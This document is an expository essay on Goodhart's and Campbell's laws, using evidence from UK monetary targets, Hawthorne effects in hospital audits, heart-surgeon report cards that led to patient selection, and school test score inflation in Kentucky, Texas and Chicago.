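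The government also had an incentive to manage £M3. Goodhart adds in *Goodhart's law* that authorities who have set a target want to show that they have met it, and may change their own behaviour or tolerate manipulation by others. In the early 1980s the government sold more debt than it needed to cover its borrowing. Buyers paid for the debt out of their bank deposits, which reduced £M3. Critics said the extra sales also let companies profit by borrowing money and redepositing it, although the Bank did not think such trades had distorted £M3 much.

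But these effects cannot explain most of what happened. The Bank watched M1 throughout the 1970s, while the government targeted £M3. The two often behaved differently. In the year to October 1977, M1 grew by 19.2% and £M3 by 7.9% (Hansard, 1978). Bank research published in 1978 found reasonably stable relations for M1. Then banks began to pay interest on current accounts, which gave people a reason to keep savings in them, and the M1 equations broke down too. John Trundle, a Bank economist who updated them in 1982, concluded that they had become "useless for policy". M1 became a target at about that time, but the equations had to fit years of earlier data.

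Another relationship that nobody targeted remained reliable. Hotson recalls that the Bank's most robust money equation predicted demand for banknotes from consumer spending. The Bank used it to decide how many notes to print.

West Germany began publishing monetary targets in late 1974, before Britain did, but in 1986 the Governor of the Bank of England still described the German relation between money and incomes as enviably predictable, though perhaps starting to shift. He suggested that German banks, which had long offered a full range of services, faced less of the new competition between different kinds of lender. Twelve years of targeting had not destroyed the relation, but one country cannot settle whether targeting does so, since a government is also more likely to keep a target that is working.

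The Governor's explanation for Britain was mainly deregulation and new products. When the government abolished exchange controls in 1979, banks could avoid the corset by doing business abroad, so the corset had to end too. Banks then moved into mortgages and competed with building societies for deposits. Accounts that paid no interest or required seven days' notice fell from 71% of the large London banks' deposits in 1980 to 41% in 1985. Household debt rose from about 40% of annual income to almost 70%, while many households also built up savings. A family that borrowed against its house and left some of the money in the bank would add to broad money without necessarily spending more.

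The Governor could not say how much of the growth each of these changes had caused. He also gave some weight to higher real interest rates, which made deposits more attractive. Still, M1 failed along with £M3, which deregulation and competition can explain more easily than the £M3 target can.

Some of the relations may never have been very good. In *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, Goodhart (1992) recalls that equations for the demand for money "multiplied like rabbits", and that many looked stable and then collapsed. If economists try enough equations on a short run of data, some will fit by luck. Targets or deregulation would then not be needed to explain why those equations later failed.

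### Missing money and the Lucas critique

In a 1976 paper, the economist Stephen Goldfeld called a similar failure in the United States "the case of the missing money". An equation that had predicted American M1 well until 1973 began to predict much more money than people held. The error was in the opposite direction from Britain's, where broad money had grown faster than the equations predicted. The gap opened in 1974, a year before the United States adopted published monetary targets. Economists later attributed much of it to companies that had found ways to keep less idle cash in accounts that paid no interest. The companies did this to earn more on their cash, not to mislead the Federal Reserve.

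In the same year, another American economist, Robert Lucas, gave a more general reason to distrust such equations. People base their decisions partly on how they expect policy to work, so a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique. Suppose firms have learned that the central bank never reverses a burst of money growth. When money grows quickly, they expect inflation and raise their prices. If the bank then adopts a policy of reversing every burst, firms have less reason to raise prices, and the old relation between money and prices weakens. Goodhart suspects that his own law became popular, especially in Britain, because it seemed simpler. He mentions a 2003 paper by Alec Chrystal and Paul Mizen on the law's origins and meaning as an example of how seriously people came to take it.

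The same reasoning applies to a change in banking rules. Suppose bank deposits pay a fixed 2% and other investments pay 6%. If the central bank pushes the return on other investments up to 8%, the gain from moving money out of deposits grows from 4 percentage points to 6, so some people move it and broad money falls. An equation fitted to data from when the deposit rate was fixed would capture this response. Now suppose banks are free to compete and always pay one point less than other investments. The same increase raises the deposit rate from 5% to 7%. The gap stays at one point, so people have no new reason to move their money, and the equation would wrongly predict a fall in broad money.

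Everyone in this example wants a good return and has no stake in what the central bank concludes, so Frankel and Kartik's model would predict no distortion. The example also doesn't depend on the central bank targeting broad money when the rules change. When the government stopped targeting broad money in 1987, the Building Societies Act had just come into effect, allowing building societies to compete with banks in more kinds of business. Without a target, the government no longer had a reason to manipulate the figure, but the new competition could still change what a given rate of money growth implied about spending.

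## Doctors and nurses who know they are being observed

Hospital staff can often see the person who is measuring them, unlike savers whose deposits count towards the money supply. They may work more carefully just because someone is watching, even if the observer's notes have no consequences. This is the Hawthorne effect, named after a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago where researchers varied the lighting in the 1920s. Some of the clearest evidence comes from hand washing, because electronic dispensers record how often staff use them when no observer is there.

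### Hand washing in and out of sight

Hospitals commonly check hand hygiene by sending an auditor to a ward to record how often staff clean their hands when they should. This percentage is the ward's compliance. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, studied how auditors affect the hand cleaning they record. For eight months, an electronic system on two organ transplant wards logged every use of soap and alcohol rub and tracked the auditors through tags they wore. Neither the staff nor the auditors knew the study's purpose.

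| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour | What the comparison helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 | |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 | A busy time of day |
| The same dispensers the week before | 1.07 | A part of the ward that is always busy |
| 1–5 minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 | Auditors going where staff were already washing |

Hand hygiene increased in hallways where staff could see the auditor but did not change significantly inside patients' rooms. Srigley and colleagues conclude that the increase casts doubt on the compliance rates hospitals publish.

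A hospital cannot correct its figures by dividing them by three, though. The system counted uses of a dispenser but not the occasions when staff should have used one, so it did not measure compliance. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues counted both on two transplant wards in Toronto. Over the whole study, staff cleaned their hands at about 40% of opportunities. They used dispensers about 2.5 times as often in the room nearest an auditor, with a smaller increase further away, and the effect did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. *Keeping an Eye on Hand Hygiene* (2020), a summary by UHN, the hospital network where the study took place, puts compliance at around 80% with auditors present. But the increase depended on when and where the audit happened, so no single correction would work for every audit.

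Auditors seem to count fairly accurately, but the periods they observe are not typical. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes an intensive care unit in São Paulo where auditors recorded 65% compliance and an electronic system running at the same time recorded 71%. When no auditor was present, the system recorded 40%.

### Three explanations for one audit figure

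Staff on a ward might usually clean their hands at 40% of opportunities, while an auditor records 80%. This could happen in at least three ways.

| What staff do | Times they clean their hands during the audit | Compliance recorded | Compliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a lasting habit | 80 of 100 | 80% | 80% |
| Clean more only while watched | 80 of 100 | 80% | 40% |
| Put off tasks before which they would not have cleaned their hands | 40 of 50 | 80% | 40% or lower |

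*Impact of observing hand hygiene in practice and research* warns that health workers may defer or avoid activities that require hand hygiene while an auditor is there, and that guidelines do not address this. Recorded compliance then improves, even though staff clean their hands only as often as before. Compliance may even be lower after the auditor leaves, when staff catch up on the postponed tasks.

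If the habit lasts, the audit is a good guide to how staff behave when unobserved, though not to how they behaved before the audit. That limitation matters little to a hospital whose aim is clean hands. If staff put tasks off, the audit mostly measures how much work can wait. The dispenser counts suggest that the Toronto wards belong in the middle row, because dispenser use rose while the auditor was there and soon fell back.

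When staff improve only while watched, the audit can still show which wards are better if every ward improves by a similar amount, but this is unlikely. According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, the report of an expert task force, the effect depends partly on how low compliance was to begin with and how easy it is to comply. A ward at 40% compliance has more room to improve than a ward at 70%, so the audit will tend to make the two look more alike than they are.

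### Doctors in Tanzania

*Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect* (Leonard and Masatu, 2006) reports a large reaction among doctors in the Arusha region of Tanzania when a research team observed them in their clinics. The researchers told the doctors explicitly that the study would not affect them, and gave them no feedback. The doctors therefore had less at stake than nurses, who might worry about how their ward will look when their hospital publishes audit results.

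A researcher who sits in on consultations cannot see what the doctor did before the researcher arrived. *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap* (Leonard and Masatu, 2008) therefore draws on interviews with 320 patients at 11 facilities. The team asked patients as they left which of the questions and examinations in the Tanzanian guidelines the doctor had carried out. Some patients had seen the doctor before the team arrived, some had seen the doctor with a researcher in the room, and others had seen colleagues whom nobody observed. Where researchers had recorded the same items themselves, their records agreed well with the patients' answers.

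Quality was steady before the team arrived, rose by 13 percentage points when it arrived, and then declined. It was back near its old level between the 10th and 15th consultations, although the researcher was still in the room. Quality did not change significantly among the unobserved colleagues, so having a research team elsewhere in the building was not enough to cause the effect.

Leonard and Masatu suggest that doctors at first feel they should act professionally in front of a fellow doctor, and that this feeling fades when the visitor says nothing. Career concerns are a less likely explanation, since the doctors' future wages did not depend on the visit.

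In one model, a doctor's quality of care is q = λ(s) · θ, where θ (theta) is the best care the doctor can give and λ (lambda) is the fraction of it the doctor actually gives, which rises with scrutiny, s. A doctor with a θ of 80 who normally gives half of it scores 40, and one with a θ of 60 who normally gives nine-tenths scores 54. If a visitor's arrival brings both up to their best, they score 80 and 60, and the doctor who usually gives worse care looks better. The first few consultations then reflect the doctors' ability, while later ones reflect their usual practice.

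The differences between the real doctors shrank, but the doctors did not change places like this. Leonard and Masatu's regression implies that doctors in government clinics carried out about 51% of the required items before a researcher began to watch and about 61% after. Doctors elsewhere stayed at about 66%. Observation cut the gap from roughly 15 percentage points to 5, although this estimate comes from only nine facilities and is imprecise. Their explanation is that the doctors who hardly reacted were already working near their best.

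In clinics whose managers had more control over staff and money, doctors asked more questions when the researchers first arrived but did not examine patients more thoroughly. This raised their checklist scores, but patients probably benefited little. When the researchers used actors with scripted illnesses to test doctors, physical examination was associated with correct diagnoses, while asking more questions made little difference.

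In most organisations where doctors reacted to being observed, they ordered more laboratory tests, but in one they ordered fewer. Some of the researchers had already suspected that this organisation was selling patients tests that their symptoms did not call for, and a manager there confirmed that it had asked doctors to order more of them. The drop was informative because a high test rate alone could also have reflected sicker patients or more careful doctors.

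### The evidence from Hawthorne, and from everywhere else

In the familiar Hawthorne story, output rose every time the researchers changed the factory's lighting, even when they dimmed it. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, traced the original data, which scholars thought had been destroyed, to archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Output did rise on the days when new lighting began, but the factory always changed the lights on a Sunday, and output rose just as sharply on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same.

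Output also fell when the experiments paused for the summer, but it fell in the same way in two rooms that were no longer part of the experiment, so the drop doesn't show that workers eased off once the attention stopped. By one estimate, output was 3–4% higher while experiments were under way, but this difference disappeared when Levitt and List allowed for what was happening in each room and month. The slight evidence that remains is that workers responded a little more to changes in artificial light, which they knew the experimenters controlled, than to changes in daylight.

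The Hawthorne data are a weak test of monitoring because the company often kept recording output in rooms where it was not experimenting. Comparing those rooms with the experimental rooms shows what the experiments added, but would miss any effect that recording had on all of them.

Results from later studies vary widely. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to measure the effect. Twelve reported a statistically significant effect of some kind, and five clearly found none. Across eight studies of people who were observed or knew they were being studied, the pooled odds ratio was 1.21, enough to raise a behaviour from 50% of the time to about 55%. In the five randomised trials that could be combined, the odds ratio was only 1.06, and the data were compatible with no effect. By comparison, the rise from 40% to 80% in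 Toronto is an odds ratio of 6.

McCambridge and colleagues doubt there is a single Hawthorne effect to estimate, since the result seems to depend heavily on the task and the setting. The effect can vary just as much within one study. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, a review of research in poorer countries, cites a comparison between observed doctors and doctors treating "standardised patients", actors posing as ordinary patients. Observed care scored a median of 16.4 points higher, but the difference ranged from 1.7 points lower to 61.1 points higher depending on the indicator.

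In *Assessing the Quality of Sick Child Care Provided by Community Health Workers*, observation made no clear difference. According to their registers, health workers correctly managed major illnesses in 66% of the children they treated in front of a survey team and 68% of those they had treated earlier. Observation could still have changed care in ways the workers didn't record.

### When a question changes later behaviour

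Observation can also change what people do after it ends. For *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates*, Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011) ran five field studies in which they randomly chose whom to survey about their health or household finances. They then tracked whether people used a related product, using data other than the participants' own reports.

In the three health studies, being surveyed made people more likely to use water treatment products or take up medical insurance. In the two studies of small loans, it had no detectable effect on borrowing. Zwane and colleagues suggest that people have limited attention, and being asked about something they had been neglecting can remind them of it. This could happen even if no one cared about impressing the interviewer.

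*Learning from the experiences of pregnant women participating in a research study* reports a similar effect from interviews with participants. Repeated questionnaires about hygiene made most of the women think about their habits, and some changed them. One woman noticed she was being more careful because of the form and wondered how that affected the results.

Such a change may be good for the person and still mislead the researcher. Frequent questions about diarrhoea biased Zwane and colleagues' estimates of how much a cleaner water source helped. One possible reason is that the questions prompt families to treat their water at home, so a cleaner source helps them less. The survey may then describe those families accurately but be a poor guide to families that nobody surveys.

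### Waiting, hiding and automating

The Tanzanian results suggest that doctors get used to being observed, but discarding the first 10 or 15 consultations to allow for this would often leave no data. The team had data on an average of only 11 consultations per doctor after it arrived, and some rural clinics saw few patients all day.

Staying longer makes observations more accurate when staff already know about the observer, but less accurate when the observer's purpose is concealed. In a trial of hand-hygiene reminder signs, *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, observers stood in the hallway with a cover story. They stayed for no more than 15 minutes at a time because earlier work had found that compliance tends to rise after about that long, perhaps as staff begin to realise what the observer is doing.

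Standardised patients, actors who visit clinicians unannounced, can hide the measurement completely. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects*, a guide for medical teachers, reports that only 5% of clinicians cleaned their hands before an examination when observed by such actors. But this method requires deception. A doctor cannot agree to a particular visit without learning which patient is the actor, and staff who discover that a stranger in the hallway was using a cover story have reason to distrust the next one.

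Automatic dispensers avoid most of this by measuring all the time, which leaves little unobserved behaviour for the figures to misrepresent, even if staff wash more because of the sensors. However, a dispenser also counts spills and use by visitors, and *Evaluating automatic hand hygiene monitoring systems* cites one system whose average accuracy was only 60%. Unlike a trained observer, dispensers also cannot detect all the moments in patient care when staff should clean their hands.

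Asking permission can remind people that someone is watching. In *Development of a video-observation method for examining doctors’ clinical and interpersonal skills*, researchers filmed consultations at a Nigerian hospital with the doctors' agreement. About a third of the doctors had reservations at first, and five of the nine recommended placing the camera less conspicuously. Two proposed asking for consent on a different day from the filming, so that doctors would be less conscious of the recording while they worked.

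## Published death rates for heart surgeons

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish how many of each heart surgeon's patients died. The surgeons had more at stake than the doctors in Tanzania whose consultations researchers observed. Neither state set a target death rate, but many surgeons seem to have become less willing to operate on very sick patients, which can lower a surgeon's published death rate without improving the surgery.

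### What the two states published

The "report cards" covered coronary artery bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to route blood around a blocked heart artery. New York began publishing death rates for each hospital in December 1990 and for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992.

Heart surgeons began recording their results in the 1950s and 1960s, mainly to learn from them, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). Publication later made the figures matter for surgeons' reputations, for regulators and sometimes in legal disputes.

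New York and Pennsylvania attached no target, bonus or fine to a surgeon's death rate. But *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) points out that many insurers and groups of large employers use such information to decide which doctors and hospitals to include in their networks. A surgeon with a poor rate could therefore lose patients even if no patient read the report.

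### Observed and expected deaths

A raw death rate would penalise surgeons who take difficult cases, so both states used risk adjustment. Analysts fit an equation to the records of bypass patients across the state. The equation estimates each patient's chance of dying from recorded facts such as age, diabetes and heart failure. Adding up these chances for one surgeon's patients gives the number of deaths to expect if the surgeon's results are average. In New York's version, the adjusted rate is

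(observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × the state's overall death rate.

Suppose the state's overall rate is 3%, and two surgeons each operate on 200 patients.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a predicted risk of 2% | 150 | 200 |
| Patients with a predicted risk of 10% | 50 | 0 |
| Expected deaths | 3 + 5 = 8 | 4 |
| Observed deaths | 8 | 6 |
| Raw death rate | 4% | 3% |
| Adjusted death rate | 3% | 4.5% |

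B has the lower raw death rate but the higher adjusted rate, because B's patients were healthier and more of them died than the equation predicted. The difference could still be luck, since a surgeon of average skill with B's patients would have six or more deaths about one time in five.

### How turning patients away improves a score

The equation can adjust only for what is in the records. Suppose the records list diabetes and heart failure for all 50 of A's high-risk patients, but half have mild forms and a true risk of 5%, and half have severe forms and a true risk of 15%. The equation assigns each of them a risk of 10%, but a surgeon who examines them can tell which ones have the severe forms.

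| What A does | Expected deaths | Actual deaths, on average | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates on all 200 | 8 | 8 | 3% |
| Turns away the 25 severe cases | 5.5 | 4.25 | 2.3% |
| Turns away 25 of the 50 at random | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3% |

Surgeon A does not lower the adjusted death rate on average by avoiding patients whose records show high risk, because expected deaths fall along with actual deaths. But A can cut the rate by almost a quarter, without getting any better at surgery, by avoiding patients who are sicker than their records suggest. If most surgeons in the state did this, analysts who refitted the equation would find a lower risk for patients with diabetes and heart failure. Any surgeon who kept accepting the severe cases would then look worse than average.

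Dranove and colleagues give two reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even when they have no information about them beyond what the equation includes. Good and bad surgeons probably differ most in how well they treat very sick patients, so a weak surgeon who operates only on healthier people is harder to identify. Surgeons may also fear bad luck. A few unexpected deaths could put a surgeon at the bottom of a published list, and the harm to their reputation may outweigh the gain from a run of good luck.

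### Following everyone who had a heart attack

Bypass surgery is usually planned, which gives surgeons time to choose their patients. If they avoid sick patients, deaths after surgery will fall even if nobody's care improves. Dranove and colleagues therefore studied nearly 1.8 million older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, who entered hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons have little influence over who belongs to this group, because a heart attack is an emergency and patients nearly always stay at the hospital where they first arrive.

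The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in all other states, and separately with those in Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. They judged how ill patients had been before admission by hospital spending on each patient in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994, the average of this spending, adjusted for inflation, changed as follows.

| | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey |
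|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |

Heart attack patients' health followed much the same trend everywhere, but bypass patients became noticeably healthier in the two states with report cards. Prior spending is a crude measure of health, since about 70% of heart attack patients had none. But the result fits a 1996 survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

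Report cards raised a heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients, meaning those who had, became less likely to have angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery from the inside with a balloon. The report cards did not cover angioplasty, and Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals had become more cautious about any invasive treatment for sick patients.

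Hospital spending on heart attack patients rose by about 3–4%, although the rise was not statistically significant when compared with the three neighbouring states. Healthier patients gained very little from the extra spending. Relative to healthier patients, sicker patients had a rise of about 2.3 percentage points in readmissions for heart failure, from an overall base of 9.4%, and about 0.5 points in repeat heart attacks, from a base of 5.5%. Deaths among sicker patients also rose in one version of the analysis but not in the other.

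One clear benefit of the report cards was that more of the severely ill heart attack patients ended up at teaching hospitals, which probably offered better care on average. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the report cards did more harm than good in the short run, but their data cover at most the first four years. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might stop operating and others might improve.

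### Why other studies reached happier conclusions

*The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found no loss of access to surgery. Between 1987 and 1992, the share of older New Yorkers who left the state for bypass surgery fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. Older New Yorkers who had a heart attack became more likely to have a bypass. Deaths within 30 days of the operation fell by 33%, compared with 19% nationally.

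Much of this is compatible with what Dranove and colleagues found. Both studies report more bypasses after heart attacks, but only the later one shows that the extra operations went to healthier people. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, they too found that deaths fell, by about one percentage point over a year. Their data can therefore lead to either conclusion, depending on whether the analysis includes people who did not have surgery.

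Peterson and colleagues report that New York's bypass patients were becoming riskier before surgery, while Dranove and colleagues found that those in New York and Pennsylvania were becoming healthier. The two studies covered different places and years. Peterson and colleagues' data stopped at the end of 1992, when New York had only just begun to name surgeons, and according to California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*, they cautioned that surgeons might have changed their practice since. Some of the fall in deaths may well reflect better surgery. But a study of people who had surgery cannot show what happened to patients surgeons turned away, so the heart attack data are better evidence about how surgeons selected patients.

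### The same problem with stents

Several states later published death rates for percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), the modern form of angioplasty, in which the doctor often leaves a small tube called a stent in the artery. *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) compared New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania with seven nearby states that did not publish death rates. In 2010, 37.7% of Medicare patients with a heart attack had PCI in the three reporting states, compared with 42.7% in the other seven.

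States differ in many ways, so comparing Massachusetts before and after it began publishing gives more useful evidence. Its PCI rate barely changed, from 40.6% to 41.1%, while the rate in the comparison states rose from 41.8% to 45.6%. The difference was larger among patients in cardiac arrest or in shock, when the heart cannot pump enough blood. Their rate stayed at about 44% in Massachusetts but rose from 36.6% to 44.8% in the other states.

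Joynt and colleagues found no difference in overall deaths between reporting and non-reporting states, perhaps because many of the procedures that doctors avoided would have done little good. But *Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality* (Waldo, McCabe and colleagues, 2015), which included younger patients and counted deaths in hospital, found that the odds of dying after a heart attack were 21% higher in New York and Massachusetts than in six nearby states. In the two reporting states, the odds were 29% lower for patients who had PCI and 30% higher for those who did not.

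Patient selection would produce this split between the two groups. If doctors stop treating the patients most likely to die, the death rate falls among treated patients and can rise among untreated ones, even if the total number of deaths stays the same. Whether patients are worse off depends on that total, and the two studies disagree about it. Waldo and colleagues also compared states without including a period before publication, so other differences between the states could explain part of their result.

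Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, say that reviews of the wider research find mostly positive effects on patients, although results vary widely between studies. An average of these results would be too favourable if many of the studies counted only people who had the procedure.

### Losing patients or losing face

Publishing death rates can put pressure on surgeons by sending their patients elsewhere, but the evidence that patients use the ratings is mixed. An earlier study cited by Dranove and colleagues found that highly rated surgeons and hospitals in New York gained market share. But the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings* describes a study of 31 New York hospitals from 1989 to 2002 by Ashish Jha, who saw no real evidence that patients used the information to choose a better hospital. Surgeons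 with poor ratings were nevertheless more likely to change profession.

Jha also found that patients could greatly reduce their chance of dying by choosing a top performer, and took this as a sign that the reporting system was good. The ratings evidently still carried information, but this finding does not show how much of it was about skill, because a surgeon who avoided unusually sick patients every year would also have consistently low death rates.

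The economist Jonathan Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, tried to separate surgeons' response to the financial incentive created by report cards from their response to the information in them. Surgeons in Pennsylvania already knew how many of their own patients died, but the report cards gave them new information about how they compared with their peers after risk adjustment. Kolstad estimated how strongly patients' choices depended on quality, and hence how much a surgeon stood to earn by improving. He found that surgeons responded about four times as strongly to the new information as to the financial incentive.

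This suggests that showing surgeons the comparison privately might have produced much of the improvement. Concern for reputation could still have played a part, since Kolstad's "intrinsic" motive covers reasons other than profit and might include wanting the respect of colleagues who have read the same report. Selection is no less likely either, because a surgeon embarrassed by a poor rating can improve it by avoiding sick patients, just as one worried about income can.

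### A ranking that became a target

American law schools show how other people can turn a published number into a target. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks the schools but has no authority over them. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, drew on interviews with law-school administrators and staff. It reported that applicants treated small differences in rank as meaningful, so a school that fell in the rankings could expect weaker applications the next year. Donors, alumni and university leaders wanted explanations. Staff felt proud or ashamed, and some schools made a higher rank an explicit goal.

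Test scores counted towards the ranking, so schools then moved money into scholarships for applicants with high scores. Some also placed applicants with lower scores in part-time programmes, because the magazine left part-time students out of its calculation at the time. Like a surgeon who turns a patient away, these schools improved their figures by changing who was counted.

### Is publication still monitoring?

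A state that only publishes death rates is monitoring surgeons. But if an insurer drops a surgeon because of the published rate, the rate works much like a target with a penalty for that surgeon. The state may not have intended this, but it cannot control how readers use the figures. Publication is therefore often closer to targeting when judged by what surgeons stand to lose. This test predicts distortion better than one based on what the state does, because surgeons respond to their own stakes, as people do in Frankel and Kartik's model.

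Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality report cards* (2012) argues that report cards affect quality and patient selection only when the public can see them. This is plausible for selection, since surgeons have less reason to protect their ratings when reports are private. But Kolstad found that surgeons responded strongly to information about their peers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about quality.

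Publication alone was also not enough to cause selection everywhere. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness instead of by operation, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence there of the changes in surgery they had seen in New York and Pennsylvania. This is a weak test, because California's report cards took effect only in 1994, the last year of the data, and both states used less detailed records. But the difference makes sense, because a report card that covers everyone with a heart attack counts a patient's death against the hospital even if the surgeon refused to operate.

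The bypass report cards gave surgeons more opportunity to distort their results. Surgeons could influence which patients were counted, and they knew things about those patients that the equation did not include. Each surgeon also had so few deaths that avoiding a handful of high-risk patients could change a rating.

Death rates can become a poor guide to skill even if no doctor selects patients to improve them. According to *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI*, most patients who died after PCI in the early 1990s had suffered a complication of the procedure, so the death rate was a reasonable proxy for its quality. More recent investigations attribute most such deaths to how ill the patients already were. Doctors could therefore have less influence over the rate than they once did.

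Report cards that count deaths by illness can compare hospitals but are of little use for judging individual surgeons, because a patient who never has surgery has no surgeon to hold responsible. They may not improve care much either. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, includes research on a programme in Cleveland that reported deaths from conditions such as heart attack, pneumonia and stroke. Mortality in Cleveland fell no faster than in the rest of the state, and the hospitals the programme had identified as outliers did not change significantly more than the others.

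## School tests with and without consequences

Dranove and colleagues could detect that surgeons were avoiding sick patients because they also had data on patients who did not have surgery. Schools allow a similar check, because pupils often sit two tests of the same subject, one with consequences for their school and one without. Researchers can see whether scores on both tests rise together, and often they do not. But the test without consequences is also imperfect, because pupils may not try.

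### A test designed only for monitoring

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US government test of what schoolchildren know in reading, mathematics and other subjects. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs it, says its purpose is to "monitor continuously" the knowledge and skills of the nation's children.

Only a sample of pupils takes NAEP, and each answers only part of it, a method called matrix sampling. In an example from the Alaska Department of Education, 62 pupils receive booklets at random, of whom 30 get mathematics and 30 get reading. Booklets in the same subject contain different blocks of questions, and together they cover far more of the subject than any one pupil could in the time.

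NCES publishes results for the nation, the states and some large urban districts, but not for individual pupils or schools. State tests usually work differently. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction says its state tests produce results for every district, school and pupil, which officials may use to hold schools and teachers to account.

A teacher therefore has little reason to coach a class for NAEP. The teacher does not know which pupils will take it or which questions they will get, and nobody will see a result for the class.

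### How a score can rise faster than learning

Score inflation is a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in what pupils have learned. It doesn't require cheating. Suppose a mathematics course covers 100 skills, and the state test checks the same 20 every year. The state then starts paying schools for higher scores, so teachers move some lesson time from the other 80 skills to those 20.

| | Before | After |
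|---|---|---|
| Tested skills that pupils know (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Other skills that pupils know (of 80) | 40 | 38 |
| Score on the state test | 50% | 80% |
| Share of the whole course that pupils know | 50% | 54% |

Scores on the state test rise by 30 percentage points, but they would rise by only 4 on a test with questions from the whole course. Pupils have learned something, but most of the gain is inflation, and anyone who saw only the state test scores could not tell how much of it was.

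### Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), a school test. According to Education Week (1998), teachers at schools that improved could earn bonuses, which totaled millions of dollars statewide, while other schools could face sanctions such as outside intervention. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported that scores rose that year in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools.

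In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether such gains were real. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to take an average pupil past about 77% of the original group. On NAEP, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores hardly changed over the same two years. In mathematics, scores rose on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but the gains on KIRIS were about four times as large.

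In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found that Kentucky's teachers had made broad changes to their teaching and had also prepared pupils specifically for the test. The teachers attributed the initial gains much more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

Texas also rewarded and penalised schools for their results on a state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared Texan results on TAAS and NAEP. Texan fourth-graders gained more in mathematics on NAEP than fourth-graders nationally, so some of the improvement was probably real. But they gained less on NAEP than on TAAS, and Texan eighth-graders gained no more on NAEP than eighth-graders nationally.

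The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between white pupils and pupils of colour. On TAAS the gap was shrinking fast, but on NAEP it was larger and growing slightly. Raising every pupil's TAAS score by the same amount would have left the gap unchanged. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more class time preparing for TAAS, which would have inflated their pupils' scores more than others'. An easy test could also narrow the gap, if many pupils already scored near the maximum.

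Another RAND team had published a more favourable account of Texas months earlier. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how that team celebrated the state's gains on NAEP, while Klein's group called them small and similar to those nationwide. The two groups disagreed about how much Texan pupils had learned, but even if the favourable account was right, a larger gain on TAAS than on NAEP would still suggest that TAAS exaggerated their progress.

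Chicago's public schools began attaching consequences to scores on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills in 1996–97. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* reports that the district put 71 elementary schools on probation that year and that staff there feared for their jobs. Low-scoring pupils in certain grades could also have to repeat the year. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, followed individual pupils and found that their scores rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities. But among younger pupils, the policy did not raise scores on a separate state test that had no serious consequences for them.

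Jacob also looked at which questions pupils had begun to get right. The pattern suggested that they had learned skills specific to the Iowa test and were trying harder on it. Meanwhile, teachers had placed more pupils in special education and spent less time on science and social studies, which counted for less.

### Other reasons why two tests disagree

These comparisons fit Campbell's law, but NAEP and state tests differ in more than their consequences. A state test may cover material that NAEP leaves out. If Kentucky teachers taught that material better, KIRIS scores would reflect a real gain that NAEP didn't measure. The comparison is most convincing when the two tests cover similar skills and differ mainly in the form of their questions.

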